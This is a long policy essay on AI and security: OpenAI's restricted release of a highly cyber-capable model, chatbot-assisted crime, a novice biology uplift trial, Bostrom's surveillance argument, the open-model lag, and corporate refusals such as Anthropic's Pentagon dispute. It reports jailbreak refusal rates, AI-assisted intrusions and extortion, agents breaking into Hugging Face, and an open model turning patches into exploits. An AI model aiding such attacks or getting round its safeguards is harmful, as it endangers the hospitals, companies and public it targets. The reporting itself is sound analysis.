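OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. This means that, with suitable tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It then planned to offer the model widely but limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and later widen access for defenders through a programme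 called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI built and tested the capability, so it did not give it up. The limit on access is a delay for most defenders and may last longer for the general public, but approved testers face little delay. These testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI would not name the organisations (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore has a commercial reason to widen access, alongside its reason to keep attackers out.

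OpenAI presents this access as defensive. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, its earlier programme for vetted users, forbids stealing data, making malicious software and testing systems without permission. But a government that finds a flaw while defending its own systems can also use it to attack someone else's. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to report such a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for its own operations. OpenAI has not said which agencies have access to Astra, and outsiders could not see what those agencies did with a flaw they found.

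For everyone else, much depends on whether the model refuses. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and blocks suspicious activity, so the true chance may be much lower. But a state's hackers have the time and money to keep trying, as GTG-1002 did with Claude.

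Restricted release can still be useful if defenders repair flaws before attackers get equally good models. How long defenders have depends on rival developers and on how far openly released models lag behind. At AISI's faster rate, a model one year behind the leaders could handle tasks only about a sixth as long. Approved users would have a real advantage, but only while the lag lasts.

### Limits on targets and limits on hacking

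Agreements have done better at protecting particular targets than at reducing hacking in general. Commercial theft from American companies seems to have fallen for two or three years, though agreements were only part of the reason, and the great powers have so far spared one another's power grids. Even allied governments struggle to agree on limits to spying on each other. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, Germany sought a "no-spy" agreement with the United States, but the talks failed the following year.

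Limits on targets have two advantages over a ban on espionage. Violations are easier to notice: everyone notices a blackout, and a company may eventually notice a foreign competitor selling its design, but a ministry may never learn that someone has copied its files. A government also has its own power stations and companies to protect, so it can gain from a rule that protects both sides. It gains much less from a ban on espionage, because it could no longer watch its rivals or tell whether they had stopped watching it.

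AI makes both kinds of limit harder to keep. As break-ins need fewer skilled people, more states can carry them out, and an agreement between two presidents covers a smaller share of the hacking. But governments will still have reasons to want their own hospitals and power stations left alone.

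## Do small bad actors adopt AI, and does fear of them push states to act?

Small bad actors already use AI, mostly for fraud, extortion and propaganda. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which AI enabled one of them to kill on a large scale. Governments fear this will happen, but so far they have responded more by controlling dangerous materials and strengthening defences than by watching whole populations.

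### What Aum Shinrikyo's money could not buy

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the most extensive known attempt by a non-state group to build biological weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. A former doctoral student in virology ran the biological programme, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

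The cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed what it hoped were deadly agents in and around Tokyo in 1990 and 1993. As far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves, probably because Aum never obtained a harmful organism. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack eventually killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

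Scholars disagree about how reassuring Aum's biological failure is. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took it as a sign that large-scale bioterrorism is much harder than many had claimed. Bleek is less reassured, because he thinks the cult's bungling contributed as much to the failure as the difficulty of the task did. Members had short attention spans, neglected technical problems, and moved to mass production without evidence that they had anything harmful. His account draws on interviews with members, some on death row, from the research published as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012).

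A chatbot might have pointed out some of the cult's mistakes, but it could have helped less with the cult's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working in a laboratory and can't easily write down.

### Cheap, simple and proven tools

Most violent groups are less ambitious than Aum. In *Power to the People* (2020), Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of terrorism, examined which technologies such groups have adopted since the nineteenth century. She found that they favour tools that are cheap, simple, portable and already widely used, and seldom choose the most advanced ones. Her main examples are dynamite, which miners and builders used before anarchists did, and the Kalashnikov rifle.

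Islamic State's drones fit this pattern. The group bought hobby drones that had been on sale for several years and adapted them to drop small explosives. In October 2016 one of its booby-trapped drones killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and by the spring of 2017 it was carrying out dozens of attacks a month, with a person steering each drone. The attacks declined as the group lost territory and its enemies bombed its workshops and jammed its signals.

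If Cronin is right, small bad actors will adopt an AI tool once it works reliably for people without special training. Chatbots and programming assistants already do. Armies will probably have swarms of autonomous drones long before terrorist cells do, because the swarms do not work reliably for untrained users.

### Criminals and bombers who used chatbots

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In February 2026 Amazon's security researchers described a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited skills who had used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Exploiting weak passwords and exposed login pages is an old method, but AI let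 the intruders use it against many more victims. When they met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one.

The evidence on violent attacks is thinner. According to investigators, two Americans consulted chatbots before setting off explosions in 2025. One was a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January, and the other bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May. Only the attacker died in each case. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given the soldier publicly available information, along with warnings. Neither case shows that the attacker would have failed without AI.

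These reports come from police and companies that sell AI or security services, and they cover only users who got caught. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer has no account for a company to monitor, so the true number of cases is certainly higher.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with the practical work that Aum failed at. The randomised trial ran from June to August 2025 and recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group could use only ordinary internet sources, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

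Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, which used a harmless stand-in to model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce.

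Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. People with AI also got further through the work, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

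The models gave useful step-by-step instructions but often got exact technical details wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people with AI found it less helpful at the end than near the beginning.

The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, organised teams or people with a year to practise, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested. Five novices in the group without AI succeeded using only the internet, which is somewhat worrying, although a dangerous virus would have been harder to obtain and handle.

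### Many people, each with a tiny chance

The risk depends on how many people could try to cause harm as well as on how much AI helps those who try. Suppose a tool would allow its user to cause a catastrophe, and each person with access has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If a million people have access, the chance that none of them does so is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37 per cent, which leaves about a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe that year. If ten thousand people have access, that chance is about 1 per cent.

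The table shows how the answer changes with the chance per person.

| People with access | One in a million each | One in 10 million each | One in 100 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 million | Virtually certain | Virtually certain | 63% |

The yearly risk of a catastrophe depends on how many people have access and on the chance that any one of them tries to cause one and succeeds. Nobody knows that chance to within a factor of ten. Suppose one person in a million tries each year and one attempt in twenty succeeds, which is close to the share of novices who completed the central laboratory tasks. A million people with access then produce a yearly risk of about 5 per cent. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, the risk would be about 7 per cent. If access instead spread to ten million people at the original success rate,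 the risk would be 39 per cent. On these numbers, a tenfold increase in access raises the risk far more than the help that the trial measured.

The calculation also assumes that people act independently. If they copy one another, or if somebody publishes a method that makes every attempt easier, catastrophes will cluster, so more years will pass without one and some years will be much worse.

People also differ in how likely they are to misuse a tool. Vetting should lower the chance per person, but not to zero. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist with authorised access to the bacteria at an army biodefence laboratory, though a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it.

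By the same arithmetic, a burglary is certain to happen somewhere every day. Governments tolerate this because each burglary does limited damage. They would have reason to take extraordinary measures only if a single event were intolerable.

### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about technologies that could make a single event intolerable. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

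Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from circulation. In reality the materials for a bomb are very hard to produce, which Bostrom regards as luck.

His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes a condition he calls "semi-anarchic". It has three features:

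- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

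Deterrence would not stop people who don't care what happens to them. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk from a technology that makes mass destruction easy by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It could be one or many thousands, and he treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers covers only about 0.3 of one such range, so it removes 10 per cent of the risk if the uncertainty spans three ranges and 5 per cent if it spans six.

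Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing, meaning surveillance good enough to catch anyone who starts preparing mass destruction. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and flags anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

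### Abuse, false alarms and lock-in

A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, points out that his argument is conditional. Bostrom holds that the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable, and he doesn't claim that it outweighs the case against. A government that cited him to justify watching everyone today would be leaving out that condition.

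The most obvious objection to surveillance on this scale is that it could be abused. Bostrom grants that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs on everyone else. He replies that his argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns. He also imagines that intimate images would be blurred automatically and the officers closely monitored. But a despot could use the same system to find dissidents, and would control the people who monitor the officers.

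False alarms are a problem even for an honest government. Bostrom expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would accept the detention of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In a country of 300 million with one plotter per million people, that means detaining 30,000 innocent people to stop 300 plotters. To stay within that limit, surveillance software could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the government would detain a thousand innocent people for every plotter.

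A government might also become unable or unwilling to give up such a system. Bostrom objects to waiting until a specific danger appears, because the system would take many years to build and the warning might last only days. He suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused, but admits that this would make oppression more likely. After 2001, American agencies found new uses for surveillance powers that Congress had granted for an emergency, which gives further reason for doubt.

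The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that Bostrom searches hard for ways weak government could end in disaster and should search equally hard for ways strong government could. This seems right, because a world government with total surveillance might itself be a black ball, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad.

Aum's history also casts doubt on how much surveillance would have helped, because the authorities had enough evidence to investigate the cult seriously without watching anyone else. Neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling near one of the cult's buildings. Bleek reports that police visited and took samples, but that nobody tested them until after the sarin attack. By then Aum had also murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son.

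### How governments have responded

Most responses to the spread of dangerous tools have been much narrower than Bostrom's system. In 1995 an Ohio man with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by post. He had not attacked anyone, but the following year Congress ordered the government to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. Partly because of the Tokyo attack, Congress also set up a programme that year to train emergency crews in 120 American cities to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. Islamic State's drones led armies to buy jammers and other defences.

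Fear of small bad actors probably caused these measures, because they followed the threat closely and neither commercial profit nor a wish to control dissent would have produced them. Cases in which this fear alone led to mass surveillance are harder to find. The anthrax letters reached the Senate while Congress was debating the Patriot Act and may have sped up its passage, but the hijackings of 11 September influenced it much more.

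Even Japan, which had suffered an attack, was fairly restrained. In 1997 an official commission refused to dissolve Aum under an anti-subversion law because it no longer considered the cult dangerous enough. A 1999 law let the authorities monitor and inspect groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder, which in practice meant Aum and its successors.

Narrow controls were possible because attackers needed something scarce that governments could guard, such as a pathogen, but anyone can copy software. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework does not yet cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. If governments can't control the tool, they may decide to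 watch its users instead, as Bostrom's argument would suggest, though there is little evidence for this prediction so far.

### Adapting to tools that have already spread

Governments can also make society harder to harm. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting what AI can do, or who can have it, becomes less practical as AI gets cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that some will release a model without safeguards.

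The alternative, which Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation, is to reduce the harm from a given AI capability once people have it. Suppose a terrorist group wants to use AI to attack a power grid. A government can make the attempt harder or riskier, for example by detecting intruders early and agreeing with other countries to prosecute them. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by using AI to find and repair flaws before the attackers exploit them. And it can limit the damage by giving hospitals backup power and rehearsing how to restart the grid. The paper calls these three kinds of measures avoidance, defence and remedy.

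Most of these measures work without identifying the attacker in advance, so they require far less surveillance. Backup power also helps after a storm. But Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation as a complement to limits on AI, and don't assess how well each measure would work. Bostrom would add that some protective technologies may always be harder to develop than the weapons they are meant to stop. A generator can help a hospital survive a cyberattack, but the hospital would have no comparable protection against a bomb that anyone could make from glass and a battery.

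### How long defenders have

Adaptation takes time, and the lag between closed and open models provides some of it. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can monitor users, refuse requests and close accounts. Once an open model has the same ability, users can often remove its safeguards.

Edwards and Emberson at Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated this lag in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), using an index that combines many tests of general ability. Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released an open model, Kimi K2.6, that scored 151.6. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released during the last weeks of the laboratory trial, scored slightly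 lower, at 150. The index does not measure help with laboratory work, but people can now download models with greater general ability than those used in the trial.

The lag in hacking ability may be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave six to seven months on a separate index. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Cost would not stop many attackers. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with one open model and $1.19 with a weaker one.

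A few months can matter. Suppose defenders use a new closed model to find flaws in widely used software. The makers take two months to repair the flaws, and customers take up to four more months to install the repairs. If open models catch up after seven months, the last customers will have been protected for a month, but if open models catch up after four, those customers will be exposed for two months.

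Publishing a repair can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can do this doesn't need a model good enough to find the flaws. Software makers would have to shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it.

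Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web that this was overstated, because hospitals cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

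The lag between closed and open models is at best a rough guide to how long defenders have. The extortionist whom Anthropic caught in 2025 used a closed model rather than waiting for an open one. Other groups may take years to adopt a tool that already works, as Islamic State did with hobby drones. Four to seven months may be enough to repair important software, but is unlikely to be enough to develop, test and distribute a new vaccine. For biological threats, governments will therefore still depend heavily on guarding pathogens, screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking who works in the most dangerous laboratories.

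## Can a company keep its AI out of surveillance and weapons?

A company can withhold its own AI from uses it objects to, but its customers have usually found another supplier within months. Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, and a supplier can rule out a use that no law forbids. According to the replacement argument, refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the work. That is at least partly wrong if the customer has to wait, pay more or accept a worse product. A company may also change its mind, and then it has only delayed its own involvement.

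### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon was recording far more drone video than its analysts could watch, so in 2017 it started Project Maven to have software pick out people and vehicles in the footage. After Google's role became public in March 2018, about 4,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

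The Pentagon continued the work with other suppliers, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over a large part of it. In 2024 the army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which had grown from a tool for labelling video into one for finding targets and planning strikes. An American military official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. Google had given about nine months' notice, so the Pentagon had time to arrange a replacement. There is no public evidence that the project fell behind.

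Google's refusal lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 it deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Google now supplies the same department with a far more versatile system than the one its employees objected to, though that doesn't mean Gemini guides weapons.

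### Three pauses on police facial recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, three large companies stopped selling facial recognition to American police within four days. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition altogether. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to police departments until Congress passed a law regulating the technology.

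Police forces had little need to look for substitutes, because most already bought facial recognition from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. Clearview's chief executive reported that searches rose by 26 per cent the day after the Capitol riot of January 2021. Microsoft said it had no American police departments as customers for the technology. The three companies that paused sales therefore gave up little business, and their pauses are a weak test of what happens when a major supplier leaves.

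The pauses have outlasted Google's pledge, but they have gaps. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract for a biometrics system that included face matching for the police. In 2024 a US Justice Department list of AI projects included an FBI project that used Amazon's Rekognition, though the company denied relaxing its ban. Congress still hasn't passed the law that Microsoft asked for. Several American cities restricted police use of facial recognition around the time the pauses began, but San Francisco had acted in 2019, so the companies were partly following an existing public debate.

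### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company investigated, and on 25 September it disabled some of the storage and AI services that the Israeli defence ministry was using. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's files.

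Unit 8200 seems to have lost very little. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit had moved the recordings within days of the August report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Several companies sell this kind of storage, and the unit had about seven weeks' warning from the news coverage. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued. Microsoft has not announced any reversal of its decision, but it acted only after journalists told it what the unit was doing.

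### The limits in Anthropic's contract

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War began while the department was already using the company's Claude models for classified work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute in detail. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

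In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept.

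Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

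Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. The same day, Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal designations followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

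### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts. The law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition, and that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Anthropic's designation by two votes to one. The law at issue covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation and held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason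 to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She thought Congress was concerned about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly built restrictions into its product.

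The wording of the two laws explains only part of the disagreement. The courts also differed on whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Lin found that it had. The department had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and its memo justifying the designation complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority in Washington drew the opposite conclusion from the timing. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without reprisal, and that the department acted only when the talks failed.

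Anthropic rejected the terms and publicly criticised them at the same time, so it is hard to tell which provoked the government. The two courts were also judging different measures. Banning defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on civilian projects, looks much more like punishment than keeping Claude out of defence systems does.

The courts also differed on whether Anthropic could control a model that the department was already using. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not alter Claude or shut it down once the department had it, and that the department tested each new version before approving it. The government dropped its claim to the contrary, but the D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Tests of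 any company's model could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision had been reported by the start of December.

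For now, the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. According to Mondaq, contractors can generally still use Claude for unrelated business. Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers they appoint should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. A commander also needs to know in advance what a system will do. The department said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits in real time if officials called, which would be of little use in a battle. It also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei had told the department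 before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier. Lin agreed that the department was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

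Anthropic's best argument on weapons is that it knows its own product. A manufacturer that doubts, as Amodei did, that its product is reliable enough for a particular use has good reason not to sell it for that use. The department could answer that it tests weapons itself and is better placed to judge what risks are acceptable in war.

Anthropic argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". No federal statute specifically limits how agencies may use AI to analyse the personal data they buy, so an agency that promised to use Claude only lawfully could still do much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. But a company is a poor substitute for a legislature. Voters can't remove its executives, and its contract binds only its customers, while a statute would bind every agency, whichever model it used.

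### What the Pentagon got instead

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's principles, in which the company says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. So on paper, the department accepted much the same limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic.

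The contract wording OpenAI first published was weaker than this summary. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Since the department's policy does not require a human in the loop, that clause may have prevented very little. OpenAI soon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work, according to press reports that February.

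The department replaced Claude more slowly than it signed new contracts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 11 September the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Its deadline for ending all work with the company was 30 September, about seven months after Hegseth's announcement. In the meantime, the department used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In November Michael said that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

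Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best model for finding software flaws and, for this work at least, did not regard another company's model as an adequate replacement. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos, and Michael himself called the model "a separate national security moment". On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made a newer version available to vetted US public-sector security teams through a government cloud service. Participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months, though Anthropic has not said how many were serious or had been fixed.

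The dispute was expensive for Anthropic, which had a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. It told Lin that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had asked about the consequences of working with it. But the company survived comfortably, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

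None of this shows whether the department has used any company's AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted to do neither. The department replaced a general-purpose model, but that doesn't mean it obtained the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow.

### Does the replacement argument hold?

| Refusal | Did the customer find a substitute? | How soon? | Known costs | Did the refusal last? |
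|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Yes, Palantir and others | By the time the contract ended or soon after | Google lost a contract; any cost to the Pentagon is unknown | No, Google dropped its pledge in 2025 |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, police facial recognition, 2020 | Yes, specialist companies | At once, since most police already used them | Small for all three companies | Mostly, with gaps |
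| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Apparently, another cloud provider | Within days or weeks | The unit had to move its data | Yes so far |
| Anthropic, Department of War, 2026 | Yes for general-purpose AI; unknown for the two forbidden uses | New contracts within hours, replacement in about seven months | Lost business, lawsuits and a large migration | Yes so far |

No customer in the table had to give up the technology, as the replacement argument predicts, but refusing still had an effect, at least in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon spent months replacing a model it had praised, contractors had to rework products that used Claude, and two courts examined a question that the department had wanted to settle in a contract. The effect was larger than in the other cases because Claude was already part of the department's classified systems. Police forces and Unit 8200 could switch more easily because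 several companies sold what they were buying.

How much one company's refusal matters also depends on what other suppliers do. Suppose that five companies could do the work and a government needs only one. A company's refusal then prevents the work only if the other four also refuse. If each of those four has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, all four will refuse about 41 per cent of the time. If each has a 50 per cent chance, all four will refuse only about 6 per cent of the time.

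Companies influence one another. IBM's announcement in 2020 made it easier for Amazon and Microsoft to follow. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which may have made it harder for their employers to sign contracts without any limits. But a government can also punish companies that refuse. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives them more reason to worry. If the government punishes one supplier severely enough to make the others comply, the claim that someone else will do the work becomes more accurate.

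Like the lists of abandoned weapons, these cases leave out whatever nobody recorded, such as a company's quiet decision not to bid. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had turned down a Californian police agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Outsiders know of the request only because he disclosed it, and he didn't say whether the agency bought the technology elsewhere. The public cases may therefore overstate how reliably customers find another supplier, since a refusal is most likely to become news when the customer already has the product or badly wants it. Customers also have reason to say they lost nothing, because admitting a loss would encourage other suppliers to refuse.
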